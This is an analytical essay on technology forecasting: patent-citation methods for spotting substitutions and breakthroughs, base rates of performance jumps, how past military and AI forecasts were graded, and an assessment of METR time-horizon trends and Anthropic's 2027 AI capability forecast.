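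#### How much history the method needs

The results for partial histories are promising but incomplete. The method uses data only from the emergence phase, so it does not need data from the years when the new technology was taking over. Uncertainty about the weights was largest at the start of the emergence phase and was close to its minimum about 60 per cent of the way through. Marr and colleagues infer that a technology's predicted label may stop changing around that point.

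Marr and colleagues do not report how many labels the method gets right when the data stop at 60 per cent. A forecaster also can't tell when a technology is 60 per cent of the way through a phase that has not yet ended. Marr and colleagues took the end dates from histories. For a new technology, they suggest estimating progress by comparing its patents with those of older technologies, but that estimate would add its own errors.

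#### Labels and missing failures

The labels depend on hindsight. Marr and colleagues say a technology has failed, and so prompts a reactive substitution, if it meets three conditions: it stops improving, nobody expects significant progress for a long time, and a new technology then replaces it. Nobody can check the last condition until the replacement has happened.

One of their examples still doesn't meet it. They list the move from supersonic to hypersonic aircraft, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound, as a reactive substitution. Experimental hypersonic aircraft have flown but have not replaced supersonic aircraft in service. The example was not among the 20 technologies in the test, so it doesn't affect the reported accuracy, but it suggests that the researchers sometimes labelled an expected replacement as if it had already happened.

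They also left out technologies that never reached a mass market, such as wire recorders, because these have few patents. They doubt that including such technologies would have changed the results, but accept that anyone predicting commercial success would need them. The method therefore assumes that the new technology will succeed and estimates only which type of substitution is under way, whereas a forecaster usually also needs to know whether it will succeed. In 1976 the method might have classified electron-beam lithography, but it could not have predicted that the machines would fail to replace projection lithography.

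### Finding breakthroughs in patent citations

Park and Magee, who doubt that performance improves in sudden jumps, look for breakthroughs in knowledge instead. They treat patents as points in a network and citations as links between them. A patent has high persistence if much of its knowledge survives in later patents, including those that cite it only through other patents. The main paths are the routes that connect high-persistence patents.

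Park and Magee compared five measures. The most successful looks for a persistent patent at which separate main paths meet:

score = persistence × paths / (1 + earlier patents cited + paths)

For example, a patent with a persistence of 0.9 that joins two main paths and cites three earlier patents scores 0.9 × 2/6, or 0.30. If it cited nine earlier patents, it would score 0.15. Citing more patents lowers the score because a patent that cites many others is more likely to join two main paths by accident.

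Park and Magee first tested the measures on artificial networks of 600 to 30,000 patents. They joined two separate networks at one patent and checked whether each measure could identify it. The measure above ranked that patent in the top three in 96 to 99 per cent of runs. They acknowledge that this was partly to be expected, because they had designed the artificial breakthrough around the same idea as the measure.

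The harder test used 33,575 real patents on magnetic data storage from 1976 to 2013. Park and Magee had used histories of the field to identify three patents behind the giant magneto-resistance sensor, the disk component mentioned earlier. The measure ranked them 2nd, 5th and 11th. Another measure, designed to detect a break between old and new lines of knowledge, which is how many theories describe a revolution, placed none of the three in its top 15. In this field, at least, the breakthrough looked more like a merger of existing lines of work than a fresh start.

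None of this shows that the method works before the event. Inventors applied for the three patents between 1989 and 1991, but the test used citations up to 2013. Persistence depends on later patents, so a new patent has none, and citations usually peak three to five years after publication. The method might still give a warning in time, because IBM did not announce its first disk drive with the new sensor until 1997 and the rest of the industry adopted it in 1999. Someone would have to run the method on only the patents available in, say, 1995 to find out, and Park and Magee don't report such a test.

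Evidence from when a technology first appears seems to be weaker. Yousef, Ye and Cheng (2026), in *Learning and Predicting Patent Technology Reuse Trajectories from Emergence-Time Signals*, examined 201,710 new combinations of patent categories. They used seven facts known in a combination's first year to predict the pattern of its reuse in later inventions. Their score was 0.914 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But the year a combination appeared was enough to score 0.874, so most of the apparent predictive power came from the date. Yousef and colleagues attribute this mainly to changes over time in what people were patenting. They also cite earlier research in which measures of an invention's later impact identified important inventions better than measures of its initial novelty. Heavy reuse also does not imply replacement, since inventors can reuse an idea for decades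 without driving out an older technology.

### Signs that a replacement is coming

No single sign is reliable, and each has a typical false alarm.

| Sign | Typical false alarm |
|---|---|
| The predicted level is beyond the present family's limit | Engineers had only assumed the limit, as with 248 nm light, or they find a way round it, as they did with water under the lens |
| Performance has stopped rising | The technology is on a plateau before another jump, or research money has gone elsewhere |
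| Science suggests that a different principle would do much better | The new principle lacks something it needs, as X-ray lithography lacked masks and resists |
| A rival already on sale performs better | Users cannot yet get the benefit, or the old technology is good enough to keep them |
| A rival is improving faster | The old technology improves in response, as the G-line did for six years |
| Researchers publish less about the rival's main obstacle | They have given up on the problem instead of solving it |
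| Universities are patenting heavily in a new field | Early enthusiasm fades, a pattern that Marr and colleagues found in their average patent curve |
| Many later patents build on one that joined separate lines of work | The breakthrough replaces a component and leaves the larger system in place, as the new sensor did in magnetic disks |

Work on a new technology can also help the old one. For example, research on lenses for 157 nm light improved the lenses of the 193 nm machines that 157 nm machines were meant to replace. Progress on a new technology's problems is therefore stronger evidence that it will replace the old one when the old one can't use the same solutions.

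Some of the signs may also never appear. Piston engines, for example, had not reached a plateau when jets entered service.

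## How often breakthroughs occur and how well each kind of advance has been forecast

When the signs of a replacement are unclear, a forecaster can use a base rate, which is how often a kind of event has happened in comparable past cases. Researchers have estimated base rates for jumps in performance, but not for changes of working principle. Others have checked how accurate old forecasts were.

### A catalogue of jumps

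AI Impacts collected technologies that its researchers or readers suspected of having jumped ahead, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin, and examined 38 trends in about 21 areas.

| Size of jump, in years of progress | Trends with at least one | Number of jumps |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10 years | 20 of 38 | 88 |
| Over 100 years | 15 of 38 | 39 |
| Over 100 years and clearly off the earlier trend | 12 of 38 | 14 |

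Ten events account for the 14 jumps in the bottom row, because one event can break several trends. For example, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic was a jump in both the passenger and military payload trends.

These large, clear jumps occurred at an average rate of about 0.001 per trend per year. At that rate, a trend has about a 2 per cent chance of a jump within 20 years and a 5 per cent chance within 50 years.

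The figure depends on the averaging method. AI Impacts calculated a rate for each trend and then averaged the rates, so a short record counts as much as a long one. If one trend has a single jump in 100 years and another has none in 1,900 years, the average of the two rates is 0.005 a year, but pooling the data gives one jump in 2,000 years, or 0.0005 a year. When AI Impacts pooled the years of all its trends, it got about 0.0002 a year, a figure that depends heavily on thousands of years of poor early data.

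Both figures are probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers went looking for jumps. Suppose only 20 of 1,000 trends contain a large, clear jump. If tips and famous stories lead researchers to 12 of those 20 and to 26 trends without one, they will find jumps in 12 of 38 trends, or 32 per cent, when the true share is 2 per cent. AI Impacts therefore treats its results as a loose upper bound on how often similar trends jump. The true rate could still be higher, since the researchers followed some trends for only a short period and may have missed jumps outside it. The bound also describes an average, so a particular technology could be more prone to jumps.

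Even among these hand-picked trends, 18 had no jump of more than ten years' progress. They included the energy of particle accelerators, the strength of chess programs, and American deaths from syphilis, which did not fall abruptly when penicillin arrived.

Whether a trend jumps also seems to depend on what it measures. Sixteen of the trends tracked a single feature of a product, such as the height of a building, and 11 of those had a jump of over 100 years. Six tracked something closer to the product's purpose, such as how much cotton a person could gin in a day, and AI Impacts counts no jump of that size among them. The numbers are small, and several of the 16 are overlapping measures of height, but the difference is plausible because it is easier to build one extremely large ship than to suddenly improve shipping.

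### Jumps without new principles

The catalogue lists jumps in performance, only some of which came from a new way of doing the task. The last column below applies the working-principle test to the ten events, which AI Impacts did not do.

| Event | What jumped | New principle for the task? |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Debatable: Egypt's first colossal stone building |
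| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | No |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | Yes: electric signals instead of ships |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | No: the first cable had already used it |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | No |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | Yes: aircraft instead of ships |
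| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | No, despite a new theory of bridge design |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | Yes: nuclear instead of chemical energy |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | Yes: rockets instead of aircraft |
| YBCO, 1987 | Superconducting temperature | Debatable: a related ceramic came a year earlier |

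Only four of the ten are clear cases of revolutionary change, and jet engines and optical fibre both introduced new principles without a ten-year jump. The rate at which one working principle replaces another could therefore be higher or lower than 0.001 a year.

A revolutionary jump can also be predictable. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, like a thrown stone, so it needs a certain speed to cover a given distance. If we ignore air resistance and the curve of the Earth, a missile launched at 45 degrees that travels a distance R has an average speed over the ground of √(gR/2), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For the shortest Atlantic crossing, about 2,600 kilometres, this is roughly 7,000 knots. The fastest aircraft in the earlier record reached 288 knots, so any missile that could make the crossing would be more than twenty times as fast.

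Grace points out that someone who saw rocket speeds rising faster than aircraft speeds could have forecast this jump. But Vannevar Bush, who shaped American science policy, predicted in 1945 that intercontinental missiles would be impossible for many years (Kott 2019, *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past*). The Soviet Union successfully tested one 12 years later.

### A survey of 50 technologies

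In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology. He reasoned that the list's editors had not chosen them for sudden jumps in progress. He read about each one, usually on Wikipedia, and judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably did not. He called 12 of the discontinuities big (24 per cent of the 50 technologies), including those in aviation, radar and transistors.

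Sempere got his lower figure of 8 per cent by applying a stricter standard. AI Impacts had found large, clear jumps in 32 per cent of its trends, so he assumed that about a third of his 12 would pass the same test, which leaves four in 50.

Sempere estimated what share of ordinary technologies look as if they had a big jump. AI Impacts started with trends that already looked as if they might contain a jump and checked how many had jumped by its measure. One can therefore multiply the two results to get about 8 per cent (32 per cent of 24 per cent), but only if the technologies that Sempere judged to have had a big jump resemble the ones that AI Impacts thought worth examining.

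Someone who had worked on the catalogue made a small check in a reply to the post. The catalogue covered eight of Sempere's 50 technologies, and he had rated seven of those as plausibly big. Three of the seven had large, clear jumps in the catalogue. If that share holds for all the technologies he rated as plausibly big, about 10 per cent of technologies overall have such a jump. But with only seven cases, the true share could be anywhere from about 10 to 82 per cent, which would put the overall figure between 2 and 20 per cent. The commenter also warned that a category as wide as robotics contains many technologies, so one jump somewhere in it is weak evidence about a typical technology.

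The yearly rates are harder to compare. Among technologies that had a big jump, Sempere found that the jump came an average of 1,055 years after the technology was first mentioned, or about 0.001 jumps a year. This matches the catalogue's rate, but mostly by coincidence, because he had left out every technology that never jumped. He also thought the figure was misleading, since people had been thinking about flight and printing for many centuries. When he dropped printing and counted from 1750, or later for newer technologies, the average wait fell to 88 years, or about 0.01 jumps a year.

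That higher rate applies only to technologies that did jump. A rate for all technologies has to include the years of the other 38, which did not. If those 38 had existed for an average of 150 years each since 1750, which is only a guess, all the technologies together had 11 jumps in about 6,700 years of combined history, or 0.0016 a year. Sempere gets a similar answer by multiplying about a 10 per cent chance that a technology ever has a large, clear jump by a 1 per cent chance a year if it does. For AI he raised these figures to about 30 per cent and 2 per cent a year, and admitted that he did so by intuition.

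One reader objected to calculating a base rate for jumps in performance, arguing that with enough hindsight and enough variables, almost anything looks continuous on some graph. The reader asked whether progress in large ships was continuous from the Aztecs' point of view. It probably wasn't, but that question is about effects on society, which the base rate doesn't measure.

### Rating 29 military technologies

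Base rates measure how often breakthroughs happen, but not whether anyone predicts them. In a 2000 book, the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon rated 29 military technologies by how much he expected them to advance by 2020. He graded his own ratings in *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000-2020* (2018).

By his definitions, a moderate advance improves performance by a few per cent to a couple of tens of per cent, and a high advance by perhaps 50 to 100 per cent. A revolutionary advance makes possible important battlefield tasks that nobody could attempt before. He calls these terms subjective.

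| Rating in 2000 | Technologies | Unchanged in 2018 | Revised in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 19 | 17 | 2 up to high (missiles, and radar and radio sensors) |
| High | 8 | 0 | 7 down to moderate, 1 (robotics) up to revolutionary |
| Revolutionary | 2 | 2 (computer hardware and software) | 0 |

O'Hanlon gave himself an A-minus. He predicted two of the three revolutions he later counted and predicted no others. But he revised ten of his 29 ratings, including all eight he had called high. Rating all 29 technologies as moderate would have matched 24 of the 2018 ratings, compared with his 19, but would have missed all three revolutions.

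The grading was also lenient in places. O'Hanlon kept his rating of both infrared detectors and fighter engines at moderate, even though he reports that the detectors had up to 100 times as many pixels as 20 years earlier and that modern fighter engines typically had twice the thrust of those a generation before.

He defines "revolutionary" by what a technology can do, not how it works. His most successful prediction of a revolution, about computer hardware, was therefore a prediction of evolutionary change with large effects. Engineers kept to the same principle and put more transistors on each chip, from about 10 million in 2000 to over a billion in 2015. That is a doubling roughly every two and a quarter years, close to Moore's law.

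Robotics was similar. The armed forces already had remotely piloted aircraft in 2000, and better computers and smaller parts made them far more useful. O'Hanlon blames his mistake on studying technologies one at a time, which hid what they could do in combination. He also did not foresee how the wars after the September 2001 attacks would push the American military to use drones. He wrote in *Forecasting Change in Military Technology, 2020-2040* that the US Department of Defense by then had some 20,000 unmanned vehicles.

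O'Hanlon expected much better computers, but he didn't foresee how vulnerable to hacking armed forces would become by putting computers into almost everything. He considers this failure possibly more important than his other one. It doesn't appear in the ratings because his list had no category for it. For 2020 to 2040 he added ten categories, including offensive cyber operations and artificial intelligence.

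### Eighty-one forecasts for 2020

O'Hanlon's book was also one of five sources for a larger study, *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018), which collected 81 predictions published in the 1990s for about 2020. Another source was a novel by an army intelligence officer.

Ten senior US Army scientists scored the predictions from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). A technology counted as available if any country had a complete system that had passed its tests, or if anyone was selling it or using it, even experimentally. The average score was 0.76. About 81 per cent of the predictions were at least half true, and 89 per cent pointed to a line of research that had made progress and was still active.

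Predictions about information technologies, such as sensors, electronic warfare and command systems, scored 0.87 on average. Those about physical technologies, such as weapons, armour and vehicles, scored 0.65. A gap this large would arise by chance about one time in 230 or one in 29, depending on whether half-true predictions count as correct.

The score of 0.76 is less impressive than it sounds, because Kott and Perconti removed vague predictions and turned conditional ones into plain claims that a technology would exist. They also gave full credit when a technology arrived much earlier than predicted, and they did not compare the results with what a well-informed person would have guessed in the 1990s. They cite a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues in which only 14 per cent of forecasts for 11 or more years ahead succeeded, but that study allowed a timing error of only 30 per cent of the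 forecast period. For a prediction made in 1996 about 2020, that is about seven years either way, so a technology that arrived in 2008 would pass Kott and Perconti's test but fail the stricter one.

The study is not independent support for O'Hanlon's method, since his book contained 33 of the 81 predictions.

An older set of forecasts shows a similar split between fields. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they thought very likely by 2000. Richard Albright later asked eight judges to grade the predictions, and they considered about 45 per cent accurate (Muehlhauser, 2016, *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*). Business use of computers was among the best predictions, and human hibernation for months or years was among the worst. Kott and Perconti report that about 80 per cent of the predictions about computers and communications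 were correct, but fewer than half of those in other fields.

Kahn and Wiener were probably far too confident. They wrote that they would agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates behind their list of 100 innovations, and they gave another list of "less likely" innovations odds of up to five to one in favour, or about 83 per cent. Muehlhauser infers that they must have thought each of the 100 was more likely than that.

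### Ninety-five dates for AI

Predictions about AI have a worse reputation. Armstrong and Sotala used a database of 257 predictions from the 1950s onwards, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. The experts disagreed widely, and their dates looked no different from those of non-experts or of earlier predictions that had already failed.

The most common prediction was that AI would arrive 15 to 25 years after the forecast was made. If forecasters were following a reliable trend towards a fixed date, the remaining time should shrink as the years pass. A gap that stays the same for decades suggests that they were choosing dates near enough to be interesting but too far off for them to be proved wrong soon. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the joke that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths, and found no support for it.

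These results show disagreement more than error. When Armstrong and Sotala wrote in 2012, nobody could grade the predictions that were not yet due. For example, a 2010 forecast that put AI the usual 15 to 25 years away falls due between 2025 and 2035. The disagreement still limits accuracy, because dates decades apart cannot all be right for the same definition of AI.

### Whether revolutionary advances are harder to forecast

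Together, these studies suggest that people forecast revolutionary advances worse than evolutionary ones, but they don't show it, because none of them sorted predictions by working principle.

The strongest hint is that forecasters did best with computers and communications. Kott and Perconti quote Albright's explanation that steady improvement in these fields was already visible in 1967. The physical technologies, by contrast, included several weapons that would damage a target in a new way. Five of the nine predictions about weapons aimed at a visible target concerned lasers, electromagnetic guns or radio-frequency weapons, and that category had the lowest average score, 0.50. But forecasters contradicted each other about laser weapons, so at least one side had to be wrong however the technology developed. One predicted that aircraft and ground vehicles would have no laser weapons, while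 two others expected an aircraft with a laser that could shoot down another aircraft.

O'Hanlon's predictions for engines, ships and armour, which assumed that progress would continue as before, held up much better than his failed "high" ratings for chemical and biological sensors. He had expected rapid progress in those sensors partly because researchers were working on new methods, such as identifying a gas from a distance with a laser. By 2018 those methods still hadn't become standard in the field.

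These findings have other possible explanations. Information technologies may be easier to forecast because they improve quickly and cheaply, whatever their working principle. A prediction that a known technology will improve a little is also more likely to be right than a prediction that a particular invention will exist. Most of the 95 AI predictions can't be used as evidence about either kind of change unless we know what mechanism each forecaster had in mind.

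Revolutions may disrupt forecasts of overall performance less, because successive S-curves can add up to a steady trend. For example, Kott calculated how much energy a weapon could direct at a target per second for each kilogram of the whole system, from medieval archers to modern tanks. This figure doubled about every 60 years until the 1830s and about every 15 years afterwards, although the weapons changed from bows to smoothbore guns to rifles. He found the formula for this trend after looking at the data, so the fit is less impressive than it appears.

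To test whether evolutionary forecasts are more accurate than revolutionary ones, researchers would need to classify a large set of old forecasts without knowing how they turned out, then score both groups by the same rule. If 80 per cent of evolutionary forecasts and 60 per cent of revolutionary ones were correct, researchers would need about 80 forecasts of each kind to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. O'Hanlon's list contains only three revolutions by his own definition, and perhaps none if a revolution requires a new working principle.

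### Breakthroughs that nobody predicted

Kott and Perconti counted predictions that failed to come true, but not technologies that arrived without anyone predicting them. They consider this perhaps the most serious limitation of their study and of most research on technology forecasts.

Of the forecasters' 81 predictions, 66 were at least half true. If another 34 equally important military technologies had appeared by 2020 and none of the five sources had mentioned them, the forecasters would still score 81 per cent on their predictions, but they would have foreseen only 66 of the 100 technologies that arrived. Nobody knows how many technologies the sources missed, so the share they foresaw can't be calculated.

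The omissions probably favour forecasts of revolutionary change. Forecasters can easily predict a better version of an existing gun, but in 1930 they could not have listed the atomic bomb, because physicists had not yet discovered nuclear fission. Similarly, in 1985 accepted theory seemed to rule out the superconductors that appeared two years later. If the breakthroughs people list are those scientists are already discussing, a record based on lists will make revolutions look more predictable than they are.

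However, a technology can surprise forecasters without using a new principle. O'Hanlon's two main forecasting failures, on drones and vulnerability to hacking, came from new combinations of technologies he had studied and from how armed forces used them. A fair count of omissions would require listing the technologies that mattered in 2020, whether or not they used a new principle, and searching the forecasts of the 1990s for each one.

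## Forecasts of AI that extend present trends

Many AI forecasts extend a present trend, such as the rise in test scores or in the length of the tasks that a program can finish. Developers can continue such a trend either by improving the present technology family or by replacing it, so a forecast that looks evolutionary may describe revolutionary change. To classify the forecast, a forecaster has to decide what the family is.

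### Three possible families

The broadest candidate is the neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training changes these numbers to reduce the program's errors on examples, so nobody has to write the rules by hand.

A narrower candidate is the transformer, a network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Earlier language models mostly used LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which process text one word at a time while updating a running summary. A transformer relates the words in a passage to one another directly.

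The third candidate is defined by how developers train a language model. They first pretrain it to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, an automatic check marks its answers, and the procedure makes successful behaviour more likely.

| Possible change | Family is neural networks | Family is transformers | Family is language models trained in these two stages |
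|---|---|---|---|
| Developers train a larger transformer with more reinforcement learning | Evolutionary | Evolutionary | Evolutionary |
| Another network design replaces the transformer, with the same training | Evolutionary | Revolutionary | Evolutionary |
| Developers keep the transformer but stop training it to predict text | Evolutionary | Evolutionary | Revolutionary |
| A program without a neural network takes over | Revolutionary | Revolutionary | Revolutionary |

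The earlier rule about levels helps to choose a column. A forecast about which tasks AI systems can do is about the whole system, so the natural family is neural networks, and a new network design is a change of component, like a new engine in an airliner. For a forecast about how much computing a transformer needs, the family is transformers, and the same new design would be revolutionary.

"Neural networks" is such a broad family that almost any likely advance in AI will count as evolutionary. A forecaster who uses this family should therefore also record which narrower families have to remain in use for the forecast to come true.

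### AlexNet's two-year baseline

Neural networks became the leading approach to image recognition in 2012. Most early entrants in the yearly ImageNet competition, in which programs label photographs, relied on visual features that people had designed. That year AlexNet, a neural network that learned its own features, won by a wide margin. The principle was not new to the task, since researchers had used a neural network called LeNet on images in 1998. The change was still revolutionary for image recognition because learned features replaced hand-designed ones as the established method.

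AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* found no jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. The best entrant mislabelled 28.2 per cent of images in 2010 and 25.8 per cent in 2011, a fall of 2.4 points. AlexNet mislabelled 16.4 per cent the following year, a further fall of 9.4 points. That equals 3.9 years of progress at the earlier rate, or a jump of about three years after subtracting the year that had passed.

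AI Impacts doubts that the raw error rate is a good scale, because cutting the error from 50 to 49 per cent should be easier than cutting it from 2 to 1 per cent. AlexNet's jump equals four years of progress if measured by the logarithm of the error, and six if measured by its reciprocal. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* gives AlexNet's error as 15.3 per cent, which would raise the largest figure to seven years.

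All these figures depend on one year's change, because the competition had run only twice before AlexNet. If the best entrant in 2011 had mislabelled 27 per cent of images instead of 25.8, AlexNet would be 14 years ahead of its trend on the reciprocal scale. The finding is therefore weak evidence that image recognition improved gradually.

### Transformers and small steps

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) analysed more than 200 language model test results from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that every eight to nine months, better algorithms halved the computing needed to predict text equally well. They also estimated that the transformer cut this requirement by a factor of between 3 and 46.

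The total saving over the period was about 22,000-fold. Because savings multiply, the fair way to divide the credit is by their logarithms. By this measure, a 3-fold saving accounts for 11 per cent of the total and a 46-fold saving for 38 per cent. On these figures, the transformer was the most important single idea the study identified, but other improvements account for most of the progress.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce the savings in computing by experiment and divided them differently. They removed improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more computing it needed. Most of the improvements reduced the computing needed by a factor of less than two. All the tested changes together, including the move from LSTMs, reduced it by a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 given by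 multiplying the separate savings.

The researchers then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to the computing budgets of 2023.

| Source of the saving | Factor saved at 2023 budgets | Share of the total, by logarithms |
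|---|---|---|
| Move from LSTMs to transformers | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and amount of training data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Small steps that help equally at every scale | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

The extrapolation is long, since the largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters and the 2023 budgets involve many thousands of times as much computing. A small error in the slope of the LSTM curve would change the factor of 352 considerably. The total also falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5, which better data or many untested ideas might explain. The exact share of 72 per cent is therefore doubtful. The finding that the transformer's advantage grows with scale has firmer support, because the experiments measured it directly.

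If Gundlach and colleagues are roughly right, the steady halving time hid one very large change of design, much as the earlier table of three S-curves hid two changes of principle. The trend is evolutionary for neural networks as a whole, but anyone who reads it as the record of a single design credits that design with progress that came from replacing its predecessor.

The choice of baseline can also make a forecast misleading. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if developers kept training one modern type of transformer with ever more computing power, its efficiency would rise by about 63 per cent a year relative to an LSTM, because the LSTM falls further behind at each larger scale. Relative to an ordinary transformer, it would stay twice as efficient. A forecast that extends the 63 per cent trend could therefore prove right even if nobody improves on the algorithms that developers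 already use.

### METR's time horizons

Most people who buy or regulate AI care more about what work a system can do than how well it predicts text. A time horizon measures this by the length of the tasks an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled human would take. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, proposed the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025).

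METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals to attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs each AI model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results, which one can write as:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

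Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50 per cent horizon, and b sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. If b is 1, the 80 per cent horizon is a quarter of the 50 per cent horizon. A horizon of two hours describes the difficulty of the tasks, but the program usually works several times faster than a person on tasks it can complete.

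In January, METR (2026) reported a 50 per cent horizon of 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR later estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which it evaluated in March 2026, to be "at least 16 hours". Going from 3.5 minutes to 16 hours takes about eight doublings, or one every four and a half months.

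Steady engineering could produce a trend like this. Suppose a program has a 1 per cent chance of making a fatal mistake at each step of a task. It has an even chance of getting through 69 steps. If developers halve the error rate, it has an even chance of getting through 138. The horizon doubles every time the error rate halves, and none of these improvements requires a new principle.

### Anthropic's forecast for 2027

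In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put the doubling time at roughly four months. It forecast that if the trend holds, AI systems in 2027 could do tasks that take a person weeks.

| Entry | Anthropic's forecast |
|---|---|
| Measure | Time horizon |
| Level | Weeks of a person's work, for example 80 hours at 50 per cent success |
| Date | During 2027 |
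| Conditions | The trend holds |
| Mechanism | Continued progress, with no new principle named |

Going from 16 hours to 80 is a fivefold increase, or about 2.3 doublings. That would take about nine months at four months per doubling, or about 15 months at 196 days per doubling, the average that METR calculated for the whole period since 2019. The dates below are counted from March 2026, and the last row is based on an assumed 80 per cent horizon that is a quarter of the 50 per cent horizon.

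| Meaning of "weeks" | Doublings needed | Date at 4 months per doubling | Date at 196 days per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 hours, 50% success | 2.3 | December 2026 | June 2027 |
| 160 hours, 50% success | 3.3 | April 2027 | December 2027 |
| 80 hours, 80% success | 4.3 | August 2027 | July 2028 |

The forecast fits the present trend. On the 50 per cent readings, it would come true by the end of 2027 even if progress slowed to its long-run average, so Anthropic does not have to assume further acceleration. It could fail if "capable" means reliable, because on the 80 per cent reading it would come true in time only at the faster rate.

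The forecast is also evolutionary, because it concerns what AI systems can do and present neural networks could fulfil it by making fewer mistakes. It would still be evolutionary if developers switched to a different network design. The forecast does not predict a jump, nor does it specify how large the effects on society would be, since a program that completes half of all two-week software tasks might transform some firms and be too unreliable for others.

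These forecasts are vulnerable because they depend on the trend continuing. METR fits an exponential curve because it sees no sign of slowing. It also points out that the early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data would produce very different estimates of where the curve levels off. A forecaster therefore can't use the good exponential fit to judge how close the current family of technology is to its limit.

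### Limits of the horizon measure

METR warns that its figures above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it used for Mythos, so the calculation above starts at the edge of what those tasks could measure.

Changing the tasks also changes the trend. When METR adopted a larger set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent, from 2 hours 17 minutes to about three and a half hours. Its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent. As a result, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. In March METR corrected a statistical mistake that had raised some recent estimates by up to 20 per cent.

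The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis, allowing for failed attempts and for tasks that few people tried. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but the horizons were less stable. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, shifting the dates in the table by about five months at the faster rate and eight at the slower one. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which might change the doubling time.

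A tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans does not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the systems, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes the early part of the trend less impressive, but it does not explain the recent pace. METR estimated a time horizon of one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and at least 16 hours for Mythos 13 months later. Those four doublings all took place above the 2-to-30-minute range.

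#### Tidy tasks and real work

A larger problem is that METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. Each has clear instructions and an automatic check, and METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks. METR also takes its human times from people who are new to the project, whom it compares to new hires or freelancers.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports how often the company's AI agents succeeded at real internal work. Between March and October 2026, their success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's type of curve to these two groups gives a 50 per cent horizon of about 50 minutes in March and two and a quarter hours in October. Both figures are far below 16 hours, but the horizon doubled about every five months, which is close to METR's rate.

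The 80 per cent horizon on the same curve rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. This fits Naam's claim in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's real 80 per cent horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than extensions of METR's chart imply. The calculation is crude because it uses only two groups of tasks, and 15-minute tasks are far outside both. OpenAI also warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they gave the agents, as the Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

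Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, also tested six models on tasks from its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Anthropic's forecast could therefore come true on METR's tasks while models still could not do two weeks of ordinary work well enough for an employer.

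METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones to its tests, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. When METR asked the models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

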